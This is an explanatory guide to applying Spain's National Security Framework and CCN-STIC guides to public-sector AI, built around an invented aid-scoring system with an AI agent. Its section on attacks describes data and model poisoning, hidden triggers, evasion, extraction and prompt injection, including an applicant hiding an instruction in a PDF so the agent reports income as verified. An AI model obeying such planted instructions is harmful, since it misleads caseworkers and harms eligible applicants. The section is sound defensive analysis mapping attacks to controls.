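# Spain's National Security Framework (ENS) and CCN-STIC guides applied to AI systems

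## What the ENS is and when it applies to an AI system

The Esquema Nacional de Seguridad (ENS) is the set of information security rules that binds Spain's public sector and the companies that supply it. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation translates the name as National Security Framework in its English version of *Royal Decree 311/2022, of 3 May, regulating the National Security Framework* (2022). A public body under the ENS works out how much harm a security incident could do to each of its systems, places the system in one of three categories, and applies the measures for that category. The Centro Criptológico Nacional (CCN), a cybersecurity body inside the Spanish intelligence service, writes the guides that explain how to do this.

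The ENS rules nearly always apply when a public body wants to run an AI system, even though they do not mention AI. How much of the system they cover and who is responsible for it vary from case to case.

### From the 2010 decree to the 2022 decree

Article 42 of Law 11/2007, on citizens' electronic access to public services, created the ENS as part of e-government. *Real Decreto 3/2010, de 8 de enero* (2010), published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (BOE), the official gazette, then set out its basic principles, minimum requirements, a catalogue of security measures and a regular audit. This decree had a narrower scope than today's rules. It excluded systems that handle classified information, and its Article 30 let each administration exempt systems unrelated to citizens exercising rights, meeting obligations or accessing information and procedures electronically. An AI assistant that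 summarises internal meetings might have qualified for that exemption.

Law 40/2015 extended the ENS from public administrations to the whole public sector, and in May 2022 the government replaced the 2010 decree. The preamble to the new decree, BOE's *Real Decreto 311/2022, de 3 de mayo* (2022), gives three aims: to align the ENS with Spanish and EU law introduced since 2010, to allow its requirements to be adapted to particular groups of bodies or types of system, and to keep up better with cybersecurity trends.

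Several of the changes matter for AI. The 2022 decree brought classified systems into scope. It also removed the old exemption without replacing it, although Article 12 still allows a body to skip some minimum requirements where a system carries no significant risk. The article on scope now mentions private suppliers, whereas the 2010 decree had a model contract clause in an annex. The second aim led to the specific compliance profile, a set of measures adapted to one kind of body or sector at a given category. The CCN validates and publishes these profiles.

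The current ENS also reworked the catalogue of measures, so that each measure now has a base requirement and, in many cases, reinforcements. Two measures are particularly relevant to anyone buying AI. The one on cloud services applies to every category of system, but the one on the supply chain, under which a body estimates how an incident at a supplier would affect its own system, applies only to the highest category. This limit matters because an AI product often relies on another company's model and a third company's servers.

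The decree came into force on 5 May 2022. Existing systems, including those of contractors, had twenty-four months to adapt, until May 2024. New systems had to comply from the design stage, so a body planning an AI project now has no transition period.

### What Article 2 reaches

Article 2 applies the decree to the whole public sector, as Law 40/2015 defines it. The decree also covers systems that handle classified information, which may need further measures because of Spain's international commitments. It applies to private companies' information systems when the companies are contracted to provide services or solutions that public bodies use to exercise their functions and powers.

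Whether the ENS applies does not depend on the kind of technology. A search of its consolidated text, as amended to 6 November 2024, finds neither "artificial intelligence" nor "machine learning". The closest references are a passing mention in the preamble of the manipulation of social media platforms and their algorithms, and the inclusion of smart speakers in a list of devices that staff might connect to the network.

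The ENS covers AI through its definition of an information system. The decree's glossary lists three elements, any one of which is enough. The first is a communications network that a body covered by the decree uses and can manage. The second is any device, or group of connected devices, that processes digital data automatically by means of a program. The third is the digital data that those networks and devices store, process, retrieve or transmit, including the data needed to operate and maintain them. A server running a language model plainly meets the second element. On a natural reading, the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), its training data, and its prompts and answers all meet the third. The glossary also defines an asset broadly, as any component or function of the system that someone could attack, deliberately or by accident, with consequences for the organisation.

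AI systems are not exempt from the ENS just because its text does not mention AI. However, a public body has to work out for itself how general terms such as "data" and "application" apply to the parts of an AI system.

### Three cases

In the simple case, a ministry runs a model on its own servers. The ENS covers the hardware, software and data because they all belong to a public body's information system. The ministry needs a formal authorisation before the model goes into service, since the decree requires one for every application that enters production.

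If the ministry bought the model under contract, Article 2 can extend the ENS to the developer's own systems. If an engineer downloaded a free open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to use, there may be no supply contract with the developer, and then the article on suppliers would not apply. Under the rules on external resources, which include products as well as services, the public body still keeps full responsibility for the risks they bring to its information. With a free model, the ministry therefore takes on everything it might otherwise have required of a supplier.

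If the ministry subscribes to a commercial chatbot that staff use over the internet, the supplier has obligations too. Article 2 requires the contract documents to include whatever is necessary to ensure that the supplier's systems conform to the ENS, such as a declaration or certificate of conformity. This requirement also covers the supplier's supply chain, as far as the risk analysis shows is necessary, so a company that resells another firm's model may have to answer questions about that firm. The supplier must also name a contact for security matters, unless there is a justified and documented reason not to, but the public body keeps ultimate responsibility.

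The words "functions and powers" are open to interpretation. They surely cover a chatbot that helps caseworkers draft decisions on grants, but it is less clear whether they cover a translation tool in the press office. This may not matter much in practice, because the cloud measure has no such qualification. Whenever a body uses a third party's cloud service, the systems behind that service must either conform to the ENS or meet the measures in a CCN guide, which must cover penetration testing, transparency, encryption and key management, and the jurisdiction that governs the data. A chatbot reached over the internet fits most naturally under software as a service, one of the cloud models the decree lists. The service also needs certification if it is above the lowest category.

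In the third case, an employee pastes a citizen's file into a public AI tool without asking anyone. The public body has no contract with the provider, and any terms the employee accepted do not make the provider a supplier to the public sector. Article 2 therefore does not apply to the tool, but it does apply to the employee's computer, the office network and the file. If the file is now exposed to people with no right to see it, the public body has a security incident.

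Several measures relevant to this apply at every category. The body must have written rules on the proper use and misuse of its equipment and services, including the disciplinary consequences, and an authorisation process that covers third-party services. It must also regulate web browsing and train staff in safe habits.

The technical requirements are weaker. The browsing measure requires a body to log web use, inspect encrypted traffic and keep a list of banned sites only if its system is in the highest category. No category requires the reinforcement that blocks every site not on a permitted list. A separate rule requires prior authorisation for all traffic that crosses the network perimeter, but a body could plausibly satisfy it with a general permission to browse. A town council with a system in the middle category might therefore comply by banning public chatbots in writing, with very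 little on the network to enforce the ban. The network controls also do not apply if an employee photographs the screen with a personal phone and uploads the picture over a mobile connection.

### The five dimensions and the three categories

Once a system is in scope, the ENS protects five properties of its information and services, the security dimensions. The BOE text defines them in its glossary, roughly as follows:

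- Confidentiality means that no unauthorised person, entity or process gets access to the information.
- Integrity means that nobody has altered the information without authorisation.
- Traceability means that one can trace an action beyond dispute to the person or process that carried it out.
- Authenticity means that an entity is who or what it claims to be, or that the source of the data is guaranteed.
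- Availability means that authorised people and processes can get at an asset when they need it.

These definitions fit some AI problems better than others. An intruder who tampers with a model's weights compromises its integrity as the decree defines it. The definition does not cover a legal citation invented by a model that nobody has tampered with, however much damage the error does, because nothing was altered without authorisation.

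A system's security category depends on the worst harm an incident could cause in any of the dimensions. The category is HIGH if that harm would be very serious, MEDIUM if it would be serious, and BASIC if it would be limited. Officials inside the public body make the assessment.

### The CCN and the force of its guides

The CCN has an unusually broad role in the ENS. It writes guidance, validates compliance profiles, authorises cryptographic algorithms, and gathers data for a regular report on the state of public-sector security. Its certification body decides which certifications a security product needs. Public bodies must notify the CCN of incidents with a significant impact. Its incident response team, CCN-CERT, supports public bodies under attack and assesses the risk of reconnecting affected systems afterwards.

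This arrangement produces three kinds of text with different legal force. The royal decree ranks highest and binds everyone in scope. Below it are the Technical Security Instructions, which are also compulsory and cover matters such as audits, incident notification and the interconnection of systems. The CCN initiates them, a joint committee on electronic administration proposes them, and the minister for digital transformation approves them. The CCN-STIC guides rank last. The CCN writes and publishes them itself, without ministerial approval, "for better compliance" with the decree. The 2010 decree made the same distinction between instructions and guides.

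The guides matter in practice because the decree makes them part of the documentation for security audits, so a body that departs from one should expect an auditor to ask why. Some guides also carry more weight than the general rule suggests, because the decree relies on them to define part of an obligation. Cloud providers to the public sector "must" meet the measures that the relevant guides define for their type of service. For a HIGH system, the security configuration of a cloud service has to follow the specific CCN guide. The guides are closest to legally binding for cloud services, including AI systems bought that way.

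The CCN numbers its guides in series, and the 800 series explains the ENS. The best overview of the subjects is the list of tasks that the decree leaves to CCN-STIC guides, which covers the stages of a system's life. The first guides set criteria for assigning a system to a category and for replacing a standard measure with an equivalent one. Others deal with building and running the system, on subjects such as password strength, the secure configuration of particular technologies, and the contents of a list of software components. The last set criteria for wiping or destroying storage media at the end of the system's life.

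Article 30 also leaves it to the instructions or the guides to set conditions for locally running and auditing a product that its maker originally offered as a cloud service. This could matter a good deal for AI, for example when a ministry wants to run a commercial model on its own premises so that citizens' data never leave the building.

### Is there a guide for AI?

As of December 5, 2026, general web searches had found no 800-series guide or specific compliance profile devoted to AI. The searches did not check the CCN's own list of guides, so such a document may still exist. A public body should consult that list before planning on the assumption that there is none.

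An undated CCN-CERT notice, *El Centro Criptológico Nacional desarrolla una metodología de evaluación de seguridad*, announces a CCN method for evaluating the security of products with AI. The method should help with choosing a product, but it is not guidance on how a public body should categorise and protect the system it builds around that product.

The CCN could probably publish ENS measures for AI without a new decree. The glossary defines a specific compliance profile as a set of measures that may or may not come from the standard catalogue, so a profile could add checks on training data that the catalogue lacks. It is less clear whether one profile could cover all AI systems, because only the preamble mentions types of system. Article 30 and the glossary refer to particular entities and sectors of activity, so a profile for AI in social services or tax administration would fit the article's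 wording.

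## Setting the security category and choosing the measures

This section uses an invented system to show how a public body assesses possible harm and then chooses its security measures. A regional government has trained a model on ten years of past cases to score new applications for public aid. An AI agent reads the documents attached to each application, looks up the rules in a database, checks the declared income against tax records and writes a summary into the case file. The Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) defines an agent in *Inteligencia artificial agéntica desde la perspectiva de protección de datos* (2026) as an AI system that uses language models to achieve an objective. A caseworker reads the score and the summary, then decides.

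### Who decides

The decree divides responsibility among four officers. The information officer sets the requirements for the data, the service officer sets those for the service, and between them they rate the harm an incident could do. The security officer derives the category from their ratings, chooses the measures and checks that staff put them in place. The system officer decides how to implement the measures and supervises daily operation. The security officer and the system officer must be different people, and neither may report to the other. A body that lacks the staff to separate the roles this way can make an exception, but must add safeguards to compensate.

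In the region, the head of the aid programme might be the service officer, and the head of the department that keeps the household files might be the information officer. The data scientist who built the model has no formal role but may be the only person who knows what a tampered model could do. The two officers would be wise to consult the data scientist, but they still decide the rating themselves.

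Each body names these officers in a security policy, which also covers how it appoints them and how they settle disagreements. A text published in June on one ministry's policy (BOE, 2026) still relies on the 2022 decree. CCN guide 801 covers responsibilities and functions, and guide 805 covers the security policy. The CCN updated both in November 2026 to give public bodies a common governance framework built on the ENS, according to *Actualizadas las guías sobre Política de Seguridad de la Información*. Older copies can mislead readers because they may predate the current decree, as does the edition of guide 801 titled *Esquema Nacional de Seguridad Responsabilidades y Funciones* (Galán and Mañas, 2019).

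### From harm to category

Annex I of the decree sets out a scale for each of the five security dimensions. Officers assign no level to a dimension that an incident could not affect. For the others, they compare the likely harm with the scale's descriptions, and they may also count harms similar to those described.

| What suffers | LOW | MEDIUM | HIGH |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body's ability to do its work | Noticeably reduced, but work goes on | Significantly reduced, but work goes on | Effectively lost |
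| Its assets | Minor damage | Significant damage | Very serious, even irreparable damage |
| Compliance with the law | Formal breach that the body can correct | Material breach, or formal breach it cannot correct | Serious breach |
| Individuals | Minor harm, easy to repair | Significant harm, hard to repair | Serious harm, hard or impossible to repair |

The row on individuals matters most for a system that scores people, but it is also the least clear. Harm that is hard to repair appears under both MEDIUM and HIGH, so the choice depends on whether officers call it "significant" or "serious". The Spanish text in the BOE adds to the confusion by using *perjuicio grave* (serious harm) both as the general label for MEDIUM and, when the harm is to an individual, as one of the tests for HIGH.

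For the aid system, the officers could reason as follows:

- **Availability: LOW.** If the system fails for a few days, caseworkers can score applications by hand. The work slows down but continues. This rating holds only while the region keeps enough trained caseworkers.
- **Confidentiality: MEDIUM.** The files contain income, family circumstances and perhaps disabilities. A leak would cause significant harm that is hard to undo. If the files also held the secret addresses of people fleeing violence, HIGH would be easier to defend.
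- **Integrity: MEDIUM.** Someone who altered the scores could lead caseworkers to refuse aid to families who qualify. Those families could appeal and receive back payments, but only after months without the money.
- **Authenticity: MEDIUM.** A false identity or a forged tax record could send money to the wrong person, and the region would struggle to recover it.
- **Traceability: MEDIUM.** If the region cannot establish who changed a score, or which version of the model produced it, it will have trouble defending its decisions on appeal.

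When a system handles several kinds of information or provides several services, the highest level that any of them requires applies in each dimension. The highest level across this system's dimensions is MEDIUM, so the security officer places the system in the MEDIUM category. The category does not raise the level of any dimension, so availability stays at LOW.

A legal citation that a model invents and unfair scoring caused by unrepresentative training data are not security incidents, so they do not affect the security category.

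### Risk analysis and the statement of applicability

The category also determines how thorough the risk analysis must be. A BASIC system needs only a plain written account of its main assets, threats, safeguards and remaining risks. A MEDIUM system needs a semi-formal analysis, with tables and a basic catalogue of threats. A HIGH system needs a method with an internationally recognised mathematical foundation. An AI project team should first check that the catalogue includes attacks on training data, because a catalogue written for ordinary systems may omit them.

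The aid system processes personal data, so the region also needs a risk analysis under data protection law and possibly an impact assessment. If either leads to stricter measures than the ENS requires, the stricter ones prevail.

The security officer then selects from the 73 measures in Annex II. Each has a code that begins with *org* for organisation, *op* for operation or *mp* for the protection of particular assets. An R followed by a number marks a reinforcement. Some measures depend on the category of the whole system and others on the level of particular dimensions. The aid system is rated MEDIUM in four dimensions and LOW in availability, so 65 of the measures apply to it, counting the one on cloud services. The other eight are supply chain protection (op.ext.3), time stamps (mp.info.4), the four continuity measures (op.cont.1 to op.cont.4), flood protection (mp.if.6) and protection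 against denial of service (mp.s.4).

The security officer signs the resulting list of measures, called the statement of applicability. Annex II sets only a minimum, and Article 28 lets the officer add measures based on the state of technology, the information and the risks. The officer may also replace a listed measure after documenting that the substitute protects at least as well. For AI, adding measures is more useful than replacing them, because the region can add checks that the catalogue lacks without waiting for a new guide.

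### What changes if integrity rises to HIGH

Suppose that a year later the region lets the system refuse low-scoring applications automatically. Some families could lose their homes before a person looks at an appeal. This harm is serious and may be impossible to repair, so the officers raise integrity to HIGH, which moves the whole system to the HIGH category.

Measures that depend on the category now follow the HIGH column. Measures that depend on dimensions change only if integrity is one of them. On that reading, 22 measures become stricter or apply for the first time. These eight matter most for the model and the agent:

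| Measure | At MEDIUM | With integrity at HIGH |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis (op.pl.1) | Semi-formal | Formal |
| Security architecture (op.pl.2) | Management system for security | Adds regular updating and approval, and validation of input, output and intermediate data |
| Segregation of duties (op.acc.3) | Separate development from operation where possible | Adds a ban on combining audit with any other function |
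| Security updates (op.exp.4) | Test new versions before use | Adds a way to reverse them |
| Change management (op.exp.5) | Record, assess and test changes | Adds planning for reversal and a security assessment of every change |
| Malicious code (op.exp.6) | Regular scans and checks at start-up | Adds a list of permitted applications and tools to investigate suspicious activity |
| Supply chain (op.ext.3) | Does not apply | Assess and contain the effects of a supplier incident |
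| Surveillance (op.mon.3) | Correlate security events and look for exposed weaknesses | Adds limits on queries, detection of advanced threats and penetration tests |

The other category measures that change are op.exp.3, op.exp.7, op.ext.4, op.nub.1, op.mon.1, mp.eq.3, mp.com.4, mp.s.2 and mp.s.3. The measures that change because they protect integrity are op.acc.2, op.acc.6, mp.com.3, mp.si.2 and mp.info.3. The region must also run its measures more rigorously, because a HIGH system needs processes that staff measure and manage, whereas a MEDIUM system needs defined and documented ones.

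The main backup measure (mp.info.6) does not change, because it depends on availability, which is still LOW. The region must now encrypt its backups (mp.si.2 R2) and keep copies of the system's configuration (op.exp.3 R3), but it still need not test whether it can restore its data. This is a problem for a model whose integrity is HIGH, since the usual remedy for corrupted training data is to restore a clean copy and retrain. The new rules on reversing updates help with the model, but the security officer should add restoration tests for the data.

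Annex II lets a body separate a subsystem that needs a different level of protection if it can draw a boundary around the information and services involved. The region probably could not confine the HIGH requirements to the automatic refusals this way, because each refusal depends on the model, its data and the agent's summary.

### The assets an ordinary inventory misses

Measure op.exp.1 requires an up-to-date inventory of every element of the system, with the person who makes decisions about each. An IT department used to listing servers and software licences could easily leave out the following:

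- **Training data.** These are the past applications and their outcomes, including any copies that developers made. They raise a difficulty of their own, because mp.sw.1 bars production data from the development environment of a MEDIUM or HIGH system. A region that trains on real cases therefore needs either a training environment that it protects like a production system or a documented substitute for the rule.
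- **Model weights.** A single file may contain the whole model. Anyone who copies it has the model, and nobody can spot a malicious change by reading the numbers.
- **Prompts.** The standing instructions tell the agent what to check and what to ignore. They work like configuration, but staff may keep them in an ordinary text field that many people can edit.
- **Retrieval databases.** The agent searches a collection of rules and guidance before it writes. Whoever can edit that collection can influence the summaries.
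- **The agent's tools and permissions.** In the example these are the connection to tax records and the right to write in the case file. The agent needs its own identifier under op.acc.1, and under op.acc.4 only the access its task requires.

Article 21 requires formal authorisation before anyone adds an element to the inventory or modifies one. This rule covers the agent's prompts only if the inventory lists them. Otherwise, an employee can change how the agent treats thousands of applicants without approval.

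The AEPD has given its own staff similar advice. Its *Resumen básico de obligaciones y recomendaciones para la gestión de IAG* (January 2026) says that teams should categorise generative AI systems under the ENS and apply the controls for the resulting level. They should also record each system's purpose, operation and level of risk in the inventory of digital assets, and tell users not to use any system that is missing from it. The document does not bind other public bodies, but it is a useful precedent from a national regulator. Its weakness is that it calls for a register of systems rather than their components, so a team could enter "aid assistant" and never list the prompts or the retrieval database. The agency's guidance on agents covers components in more detail, with measures that include lists of permitted services, control over the use of tools, and separate compartments for an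 agent's memory.

The CCN's report on AI, BP/30, belongs to a good-practice series rather than the 800 series, so its recommendations are advisory and do not change the compulsory measures in Annex II.

### Five attacks and the nearest measures

In its cybersecurity guide, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), defines four of the main attacks on AI systems. In poisoning, an attacker interferes with training or updating by planting false data or changing the model. In evasion, the attacker gives a working system an input that causes a wrong prediction. Inversion reveals information about the training data. Extraction, usually done through repeated queries, reveals enough about the model to copy it or train a similar one.

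The AEPD lists prompt injection among the threats to agents. An attacker places instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. For example, an applicant could hide an instruction in a PDF to make the agent report the income as verified.

The table pairs each attack with the closest measures in Annex II. The pairings are based on an analysis of the decree's wording and are not an official mapping.

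| Attack | Nearest measures | What they stop | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Access rights (op.acc.4), change management (op.exp.5), logging (op.exp.8) | Outsiders or unauthorised staff altering stored cases | False cases that arrive through the normal application form |
| Model poisoning | Malicious code (op.exp.6), software acceptance (mp.sw.2), supply chain (op.ext.3, HIGH only) | Known malware in a model file, and unapproved replacements | A hidden behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger |
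| Evasion | Web application protection (mp.s.2), data validation (op.pl.2 R3, HIGH only) | Code injection and malformed input | Valid answers that someone has chosen to push up the score |
| Inversion | Access requirements (op.acc.2), access rights (op.acc.4), query limits (op.mon.3 R5, HIGH only) | Direct access to the training files, and at HIGH mass querying | A permitted user who infers personal data from a few answers |
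| Extraction | Access rights (op.acc.4), query limits (op.mon.3 R5, HIGH only) | Theft of the weights, and at HIGH fast copying through queries | Slow copying, spread over many accounts |
| Prompt injection | Access rights (op.acc.4), interconnection (op.ext.4), logging (op.exp.8) | The agent reaching records or systems outside its permissions | Harmful use of the permissions it has |

Most of the gaps arise because the measures are good at keeping out unauthorised people, but any citizen may apply for aid and the system has to read what they send. Access control cannot distinguish an honest application from one written to mislead the model, and the rule against code injection in mp.s.2 does not clearly cover a misleading sentence in plain Spanish.

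Least privilege is probably the best existing defence against prompt injection, because it limits the damage when an attack succeeds. If the agent can read only the current applicant's tax record and write only a draft, a hidden instruction can still spoil one summary, but it cannot change other people's files.

Under op.exp.8, the region must log who did what, when, to which information and with what result. It need not log the model version, the prompt or the documents the agent retrieved, and without these an investigator may be unable to reconstruct a score. The AEPD asks more of its own teams, whose logs should allow someone to check the logic and context of each decision based on generative AI.

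While the aid system is still in the MEDIUM category, its security officer could close some gaps by adopting two HIGH requirements early, data validation and query limits. Other additions would have to come from outside Annex II. The region could record a digital fingerprint of the approved weights and compare it before each use. It could also keep a fixed set of test applications, run them after every retraining and investigate any unexplained change in scores. These checks would catch a swapped file or a crude attempt at poisoning, but a well-hidden trigger could pass both.

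### How a mistake comes to light

The decree gives the body several chances to notice a wrong category. The body must reassess the category every year, and sooner if the factors behind it change significantly. In the example, the move to automatic refusals should prompt a new rating at once, even if no server or program has changed. That depends on the aid programme telling the information and service officers about the move. If the programme treats it as office procedure, the system could keep its MEDIUM category until the annual review.

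MEDIUM and HIGH systems also need an audit at least every two years, and an extra audit after substantial changes that could affect the measures they need. BASIC systems need only a self-assessment, which the people who run the system may do themselves. A body that wrongly rates its system as BASIC therefore loses the independent check most likely to expose the mistake.

Missing assets are harder to find. Auditors review procedures and incident records, and check whether staff know and follow the measures that affect them. An auditor who works only from the inventory will not ask about an unlisted retrieval database, but may see the agent consult it if they ask a caseworker to process an application. At MEDIUM and above, staff must also check the system periodically for unauthorised hardware or software (op.exp.3 R1). This check might find an unlisted model server, but probably not an edited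 prompt.

ASOCEX's *GPF-OCEX 5313* (2026) directs Spain's regional public audit offices to test controls against ENS criteria in their information security audits, without reproducing a full ENS audit. The CCN can also ask to see a body's ENS audit reports.

Sometimes an incident or a complaint will be the first sign of a problem. For example, an applicant may appeal, and the region may find that it cannot reproduce the score because nobody kept the version of the model that was running that day. The model version should then go into the inventory, and the officers should ask whether they rated traceability too low. If they raise the rating, the security officer must work out the category again and sign a new statement of applicability.

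## Buying, testing and certifying the system

Suppose the regional government buys its aid system instead of building it. A software company sells the scoring tool and the agent, rents the language model from a developer and runs everything on a third company's servers. The region is still responsible for the security of the whole system, so it has to require by contract the security work it would otherwise do itself.

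### What to ask of the supplier

The supplier's proof of ENS conformity must match the category of the region's system, which is MEDIUM. A supplier with only a BASIC declaration has assessed itself against fewer measures, without an outside check. The proof must also cover the service being bought, because a company may hold a certificate for its document archive and sell an AI tool that runs elsewhere. Buyers can check this before they sign, since Article 38 requires those responsible for a system to publish its declaration or certificate online.

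The decree, in the BOE text, also sets conditions for the supplier. The supplier's highest executive body must approve a security policy. Its security contact must have management's backing and must be the company's security officer, work in that officer's area or communicate directly with it, so an account manager from the sales team would not normally qualify.

Annex II adds rules for external services from MEDIUM upwards. Before the region starts using a service, op.ext.1 requires an agreement that describes the service, sets its minimum acceptable level and fixes the supplier's liability. Under op.ext.2, the region must then measure performance routinely and agree with the supplier how to coordinate maintenance and incidents. IT contracts usually express the minimum level as hours of availability. For a scoring model, it could also include an error rate on an agreed set of test applications.

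A hosted tool must also meet the cloud measure, op.nub.1. The region's risk analysis should extend the ENS requirements to the model developer, since every application passes through its model. The region can ask for the name of each company that handles the files and for a list of software components that includes the base model and the data sets behind it.

The *Guía para la adopción ética de la inteligencia artificial* (digital.gob.es, 2026), which the government issued for public bodies in November 2026, includes a chapter of contracting recommendations that a procurement team should read before it drafts the tender. The guide opens with four principles: public employees take the final decision, AI does not reduce anyone's rights, AI improves services as well as automating them, and citizens keep their routes to complain and appeal. The first and last translate most directly into contract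 terms. The tool must let a caseworker disregard the score, and the supplier must keep enough records for the region to answer an appeal. Automatic refusals, the change that would raise the aid system to HIGH, would be hard to reconcile with the first principle.

Buyers should use older contract templates with care. ECIJA's *Cláusulas estándar para la contratación de inteligencia artificial por las administraciones públicas* (2023) describes European Commission clauses for public purchases of AI, but the Commission based that version on a draft of the AI Act.

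### Terms on data, updates and incidents

The contract should name every country where the supplier stores or processes the files, including backups and logs, and every country from which support staff can access them remotely. It should also cover the servers that run the AI model, which may be in a different country from the database. Even if the data is held in Spain, a foreign parent company may have to obey orders from its own courts about that data.

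The decree's articles contain no specific rule on whether a supplier may train its models on a customer's data. For personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation requires a company that processes data on a customer's behalf to follow the customer's documented instructions. The region should state in those instructions that the supplier may not train on the files, the prompts, the answers or the caseworkers' corrections without written consent. A promise to delete everything at the end of the contract is a poor substitute, because deleting a file does not remove what a model has already learned from it, and an inversion attack might recover some of that information.

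A supplier can replace a hosted model overnight without changing anything on the region's side. Article 21 requires the region to authorise changes in advance, which it cannot do unless the supplier tells it about them. The contract should therefore tie the service to an identified model version and set a notice period for replacing it. The old version should stay available during that period so that the region can run its test applications on both versions and refuse or postpone the switch. The supplier should also say how long it will support each version, because the region cannot go back to a model that has been withdrawn.

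Article 33 requires private suppliers to the public sector to report incidents to INCIBE-CERT, the response team for citizens and private companies, which passes them on at once to CCN-CERT. It does not require the supplier to inform its customer. The security contact should handle such communications, but the decree sets no deadline, so the contract needs one in hours. The contract should also define incidents broadly enough to include stolen weights, tampered training data and a newly discovered way to make the agent follow hidden instructions. CCN-CERT can ask for logs and configurations when it helps with an incident, and the region can supply them only if the supplier is obliged to hand them over.

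The last contract term covers changing suppliers. The Junta General del Principado de Asturias' *Normas reguladoras de la gobernanza, incorporación y utilización de sistemas* (2026), which the regional parliament's governing board approved in October, lists technological dependence among the risks of adopting AI. The aid programme can limit that risk by keeping its prompts, test applications and retrieval database in formats another supplier could use.

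### Product, service and system

Suppliers tend to answer security questions with certificates, and buyers can easily confuse the different kinds. A laboratory may have evaluated a product, or an auditor may have certified a company's service or the public body's own system.

The main scheme for evaluating products is Common Criteria, an international standard also known as ISO 15408. An evaluation under it can show, to a stated level of assurance, that a product provides defined security functions, according to slides by the testing laboratory jtsec. These functions cover areas such as security audit, cryptography and the protection of user data. The CCN is the certification body in Spain. The EU's scheme, EUCC, builds on Common Criteria and uses all five of its components for assessing vulnerabilities, under a regulation reproduced by the BOE.

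The CCN also has a lighter scheme called LINCE. The CCN's *CCN-STIC-2002 Metodología de Evaluación para la Certificación Nacional Esencial de Seguridad (LINCE)* (2018) set out a trial version in June 2018. LINCE concentrates on vulnerability analysis and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the product. According to the CCN's description in jtsec's *CCN has published LINCE methodology for evaluation of IT products*, the scheme is meant to admit products to CPSTIC, the CCN's catalogue of approved security products and services, for medium or low ENS levels.

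From MEDIUM upwards, op.pl.5 requires a body to use CPSTIC to choose the third-party products that form part of its security architecture. If the catalogue has nothing suitable, the body turns to other certified products under Article 19, and if none exist, the CCN's certification body can set the criterion to follow. On this wording, the requirement covers a filter that screens applicants' documents for hidden instructions, but not the model that scores the applicants, because that model assesses aid claims and does not protect the system. The region could therefore use a scoring model that no laboratory has examined, even though the filter has been evaluated.

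Product certificates are also tied to versions. The BOE (2025) published one for "NetinDS v2.0.2", for example. This works for software that changes a few times a year, but a hosted model may change more often than a laboratory can test it. Even for the version tested, a certificate for the filter is no evidence about the model behind it or about wording that the laboratory did not try.

A supplier's ENS certificate for a service covers the servers, staff and procedures behind it, so it is useful evidence that the company controls access and patches its machines. It does not show whether someone poisoned the training data before the model reached those servers, or whether an applicant could manipulate the model into giving a higher score. The supplier's auditor also does not see how much access the region has given the agent.

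The region's own certificate covers that access, along with staff accounts, the link to tax records and how the region supervises its supplier. The auditor compares these with the ENS and the statement of applicability. If the statement contains no test of the model's resistance to manipulation, the auditor has little basis for failing a model that any applicant can fool. The security officer therefore has a strong reason to include such tests in the statement as additional measures, so that an auditor can ask to see the results.

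A body can therefore hold all three certificates and still be running a model with a hidden trigger. To learn about the model itself, it should ask the supplier for the results of tests against the attacks in the AESIA cybersecurity guide, with the model version, the date and the name of whoever ran them. It should also get permission to run its own tests, since many online services forbid customers to attack them without it.

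### The CCN's method for products with AI

The CCN may fill part of this gap with the evaluation method for products with AI that it had announced by November 2026 in the CCN-CERT notice. Web searches up to December 5, 2026 found no published account of what the method tests, which laboratories apply it or whether products that pass are listed in CPSTIC. The method may well work like Common Criteria, where a third party evaluates the product and the CCN certifies it, but that is a guess.

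Until the CCN publishes the details, buyers who require an evaluation under this method in a tender cannot know how useful it would be. The phrase "products with AI" could cover both a firewall that uses machine learning to spot intruders and a chatbot for the public, which need very different tests. An evaluation could examine only the software around a model, or it could include attempts to poison, mislead and copy the model. Buyers also need to know whether a certificate would remain valid after the model is retrained, because if not, it could last only weeks in practice.

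### From audit to certificate

After self-assessing a BASIC system, the body declares that the system conforms to the ENS. The body may choose a certification audit instead, which would be sensible for a public chatbot that anyone can try to manipulate. MEDIUM and HIGH systems must have the audit. A Technical Security Instruction sets the requirements for the organisations that certify them.

In the region's case, the auditor's report must state where the system complies and where it does not, along with the audit's scope, method and evidence. The security officer studies the report and sends conclusions to the system officer, who makes the corrections. If the audit of a HIGH system finds serious faults, the system officer may suspend the service until the faults are fixed or reduced. The article does not expressly grant this power for MEDIUM systems. Suspension is realistic only if caseworkers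 can still score applications by hand.

The same audit can count towards both the certificate and the regular audit required every two years. An extra audit after a substantial change restarts the two-year period. The body can have up to three more months if force majeure delays an audit.

A buyer can look up one supplier's certificate, but it is hard to tell how common certification is among public systems. Web searches up to December 5, 2026 found no current official total of certificates or compliant bodies, and no figure for AI systems. The place to look would be the regular report on public-sector security, called INES in the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation's translation of the ENS preamble.

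### When a new model calls for a new audit

The decree's articles require an extra audit after "substantial" changes that could affect the security measures, but they do not define "substantial" or mention models. The following table applies Article 31's wording to the aid system. This is an interpretation, not a CCN ruling.

| Change | Extra audit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on another year of cases by the same process | Probably not | The data, access and measures stay the same in kind |
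| New version of the same supplier's model | Usually not | The region can test and authorise it as an ordinary change |
| Retraining on health records for the first time | Likely if the confidentiality rating rises | A higher rating brings stricter measures |
| Move to another model supplier or cloud | Probably | The external service, its connections and the evidence for its security all change |
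| Permission for the agent to approve payments | Probably | The agent needs different access controls, and the ratings may rise |
| Automatic refusals | Yes | The system moves to HIGH |

Retraining and new versions therefore do not trigger an audit by themselves. This is reasonable on cost grounds, since a body that retrained every month could not afford an audit each time. But the test covers security measures, not the model's behaviour. A new model might treat thousands of applicants differently, or be vulnerable to an attack that its predecessor resisted, even if all access rights and servers stay the same.

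The region can define a substantial update in its own change procedure. It could treat an update as substantial if the results on its test applications shift by more than a set amount, or if the new model fails an attack that the old one withstood. The security officer could then apply a written rule instead of arguing about what "substantial" means in the decree each time the supplier releases a model.

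### Audits and the speed of attack

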